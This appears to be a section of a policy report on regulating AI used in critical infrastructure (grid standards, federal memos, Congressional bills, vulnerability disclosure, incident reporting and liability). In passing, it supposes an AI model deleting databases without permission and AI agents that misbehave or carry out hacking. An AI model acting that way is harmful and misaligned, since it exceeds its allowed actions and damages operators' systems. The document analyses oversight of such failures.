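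The grid has the strongest rules, although NERC wrote none of them for AI. One standard requires grid operators to have a monitor that warns them when their alarm program fails, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. Another requires staff at the most important control centres to test changes before installing them, where technically possible, whether a person or a model wrote the code. A third gives operators 35 days to evaluate a security patch and another 35 to install it or plan how to reduce the risk. These standards cover the main grid but not most of the local lines that serve homes.

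In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets binding rules for federal agencies' use of AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test high-impact systems, assess their effects, train staff, monitor results and offer a way to appeal, and they must stop using systems that do not comply unless an official grants a waiver. An agency can argue that a model's output was not a principal basis for a decision because an employee made it, even if that employee approves nearly everything the model recommends. The rules do not bind state agencies, so they would not directly cover a new version of MiDAS.

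Federal agencies have also had trouble measuring the risk. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the agencies' first AI risk assessments for each sector. None of the assessments combined the likelihood of a failure with the harm it would do. Without combining the two, an agency cannot tell whether a chatbot's frequent small errors matter more than rare large errors in software that controls a power grid.

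### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several AI bills, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes the three most ambitious: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous AI models. MONITOR would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Warner has also supported safety tests before release, and in September 2026 he planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring them (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026).

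These bills concern the model rather than the setting in which an operator uses it. Testing before release could reveal that a model tends to delete databases without permission, but not that one airline's weight calculations share a server with its fare searches, or that a utility's staff have forgotten how to run the pumps by hand.

A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop a dangerous model quickly, but if 200 utilities relied on the model, they would all lose it at once. Officials would therefore need to know who depends on the model and whether they have a fallback.

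The AI Cyber Defense Act would fund help for infrastructure operators rather than impose duties on them. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes a $100 million pilot that would give operators free access to the most advanced AI models. Small utilities could use the models to look for flaws they cannot otherwise afford to find. They would then have more patches to install, so the pilot would be more useful if some of the money also paid for testing those patches.

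### The Carnegie study's agenda

Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want resilience measures in place before AI becomes too deeply embedded to change cheaply. They recommend that governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies apply practices that have already reduced the risks of other new technology in critical systems. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, exposing it to attacks they are still struggling with.

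They argue for acting now because operators will find it harder to reverse course as AI replaces staff who could have stepped in during a failure. They also argue that the current boom in AI investment gives the industry enough money and motivation to pay for resilience, which may not last. They see a general American dislike of regulation and the wish to stay ahead in AI as obstacles.

The argument for acting early is convincing for measures that would be useful whichever model an operator buys. A water utility negotiating its first AI contract can ask the supplier to keep old versions and hand over logs, and can leave its manual pump controls in place. If it waits five years, it might have to rebuild the controls and train people who have never used them. The case for quickly writing detailed rules about today's models is weaker, because developers may replace those models before the rules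 take effect.

Some industry groups have reached a similar conclusion by considering attacks. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It recommends making resilience a central aim of AI security policy, with stronger basic cybersecurity and more use of AI to defend industrial equipment. ARI (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and proposes making AI infrastructure a separate critical sector. The designation would improve coordination between companies and government but would not by itself impose safety duties.

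### Disclosing the flaws that AI finds

After the November 2026 outages, Senator Warner called for legislation requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*). Such a law would have to specify whether "AI vulnerabilities" means weaknesses in AI models or flaws that AI finds in other software. The outages mainly concern the second kind. The law would also have to specify who receives the information, which largely determines whether it would help.

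Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish the details once a patch is available, or after a deadline such as 90 days. Suppose a law required an AI company to publish 1,200 flaws on one day, and a bank could properly test only 100 patches a week. Even if every patch were ready, the bank would need 12 weeks to test them all, while attackers would have the details from the start. The bank would probably install patches without testing them, which is the kind of hurried patching the law was meant to prevent.

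A confidential report to the software's maker and to CISA would avoid much of this. CISA could see which flaws affect the most operators, and makers could release the most urgent patches first. The EU already has a narrower rule, which gives manufacturers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are using.

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have focused on the shortage of testing. They asked for AI tools that develop and test fixes as well as find flaws, and for security standards for AI agents (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). They noted that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. Experts at a panel urged AI developers to cooperate more with infrastructure operators, who could then warn developers what a fix might break (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next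 Congress to Establish Safeguards*).

A disclosure law could also discourage people from looking for flaws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the group Disclose.io, found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI protects researchers who use AI in legitimate security work. Michigan's bill treats a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. An AI company worried about liability might block a researcher whose requests look like an attacker's.

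### What an incident report would have to record

CSET's workshop found no channel for sharing AI incidents comparable to those for cybersecurity, and no agreement on what counts as an AI incident. Laws that require attacks to be reported do not fill this gap. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it covers incidents in which someone acts without lawful authority, so a bad decision by an authorised model would not normally have to be reported.

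To establish AI's role, investigators would need at least the following:

| What to record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, inputs and outputs | Whether the model gave a wrong answer or received wrong data |
| Who approved the output, after how long, and with what other information | Whether the system was really advisory |
| Which code or configuration AI wrote or installed | Whether AI introduced the fault |
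| Why staff made the change, and which tests they skipped | Whether an AI-found flaw prompted a rushed fix |
| Shared models, clouds and other suppliers | Whether other operators face the same failure |
| How investigators checked for AI, even if they found none | Whether "no AI involved" means more than "nobody looked" |

Investigations also depend on how long operators keep their logs. If a contractor installs AI-written code in September and it fails in a heatwave the following July, an operator that keeps logs for only six months will no longer have those from the installation. Investigators also cannot reconstruct commands that nobody recorded, and Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving their security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

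Investigators cannot prove from logs alone, even complete ones, that AI caused the failure. They also have to work out what would have happened without it, which they can do by giving the same inputs to the previous version or the fallback and checking whether it makes the same mistake. Because language models can answer the same input differently each time, investigators should also rerun the original model many times. If it repeats the bad command in 95 of 100 runs, the fault is systematic, but if it does so in only two, the operator should investigate why a single bad command was enough to cause an outage.

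The report should then state AI's role, direct or indirect, and separately how important that role was. AI may have had more than one role, or have been present without contributing. Investigators must be allowed to answer "unknown", or they will guess. A year of such reports could show whether outages after rushed patches are common.

Incident reporting should also cover near misses. If engineers correct 50 dangerous forecasts a year and one more causes an outage, a scheme that collects only outage reports leaves out 98% of the dangerous forecasts.

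### Liability and the reluctance to disclose

Operators have good reasons to disclose little about failures. A report can help a customer sue, a regulator impose a fine or an attacker choose a target. It may also breach a confidentiality clause in the supplier's contract, and an early explanation can turn out to be wrong. Details of a failure can become important evidence in a lawsuit. In May 2025, for example, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike, and the way CrowdStrike tested its file is central evidence for that claim.

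People and businesses harmed by a software failure often have no easy legal claim. Contracts commonly cap what a software supplier owes, and many US utilities are liable to customers for a blackout only if they were grossly negligent. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. They let people claim for injury or damaged property without proving negligence. Businesses cannot claim under these rules, and purely financial losses are not covered, so the rules would not help an airline with idle crews or a passenger with a wasted hotel booking.

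*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Such liability gives companies a reason to restrict what agents can do, but also a reason to keep quiet when an agent misbehaves, unless the law requires companies to report the misbehavior and protects those that do.

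In aviation, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. US law also keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although the facts they collect can still be used as evidence. A similar scheme for infrastructure AI would let operators learn from each other without taking away injured people's right to sue.

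### Objections to regulation

The cost of compliance is a serious objection to placing duties on small operators. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, a utility with a million customers pays 20 cents per customer, and one with 5,000 customers pays $40. The small utility might keep an older, worse tool instead. Placing most duties on the supplier, as the EU does, spreads the cost over all the supplier's customers. Lawmakers can also scale duties to the danger. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four levels of oversight for AI in infrastructure, based on the complexity of the task, the risk and the severity of a failure.

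Rules can also delay improvements. If a regulator takes three months to approve each new version, a utility has to keep running a model with a known fault in the meantime. The regulator can reduce this delay by approving certain kinds of change in advance, along with the tests each must pass, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices. But some delay is useful. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that AI tools may make changes faster than people can check or fully understand them. In that case, a required pause gives people time to review the changes.

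Security is a strong argument against publishing incident reports immediately, but a much weaker one against confidential reporting to a regulator. A public list of water plants with a particular unpatched controller would help attackers. A regulator can keep such a list private and publish only totals, or delay publishing it until operators have fixed the problem. The regulator's database would itself become a target, so the regulator should collect only the detail investigators need.

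Many operators say they already have enough rules, which is a reasonable objection for the main US grid. NERC's standards apply to an operator whether a person or a model made the mistake, and having to send the same report to a second regulator would waste time in an emergency. The objection is much less persuasive for water, where federal law requires little more than a risk assessment and an emergency plan from most utilities. It also fails for coding tools and shared models, whose developers the sector's regulator does not supervise. Adding a few questions about AI to existing outage reports would take little effort in any sector, and would be worth doing even if lawmakers rejected every other proposal.
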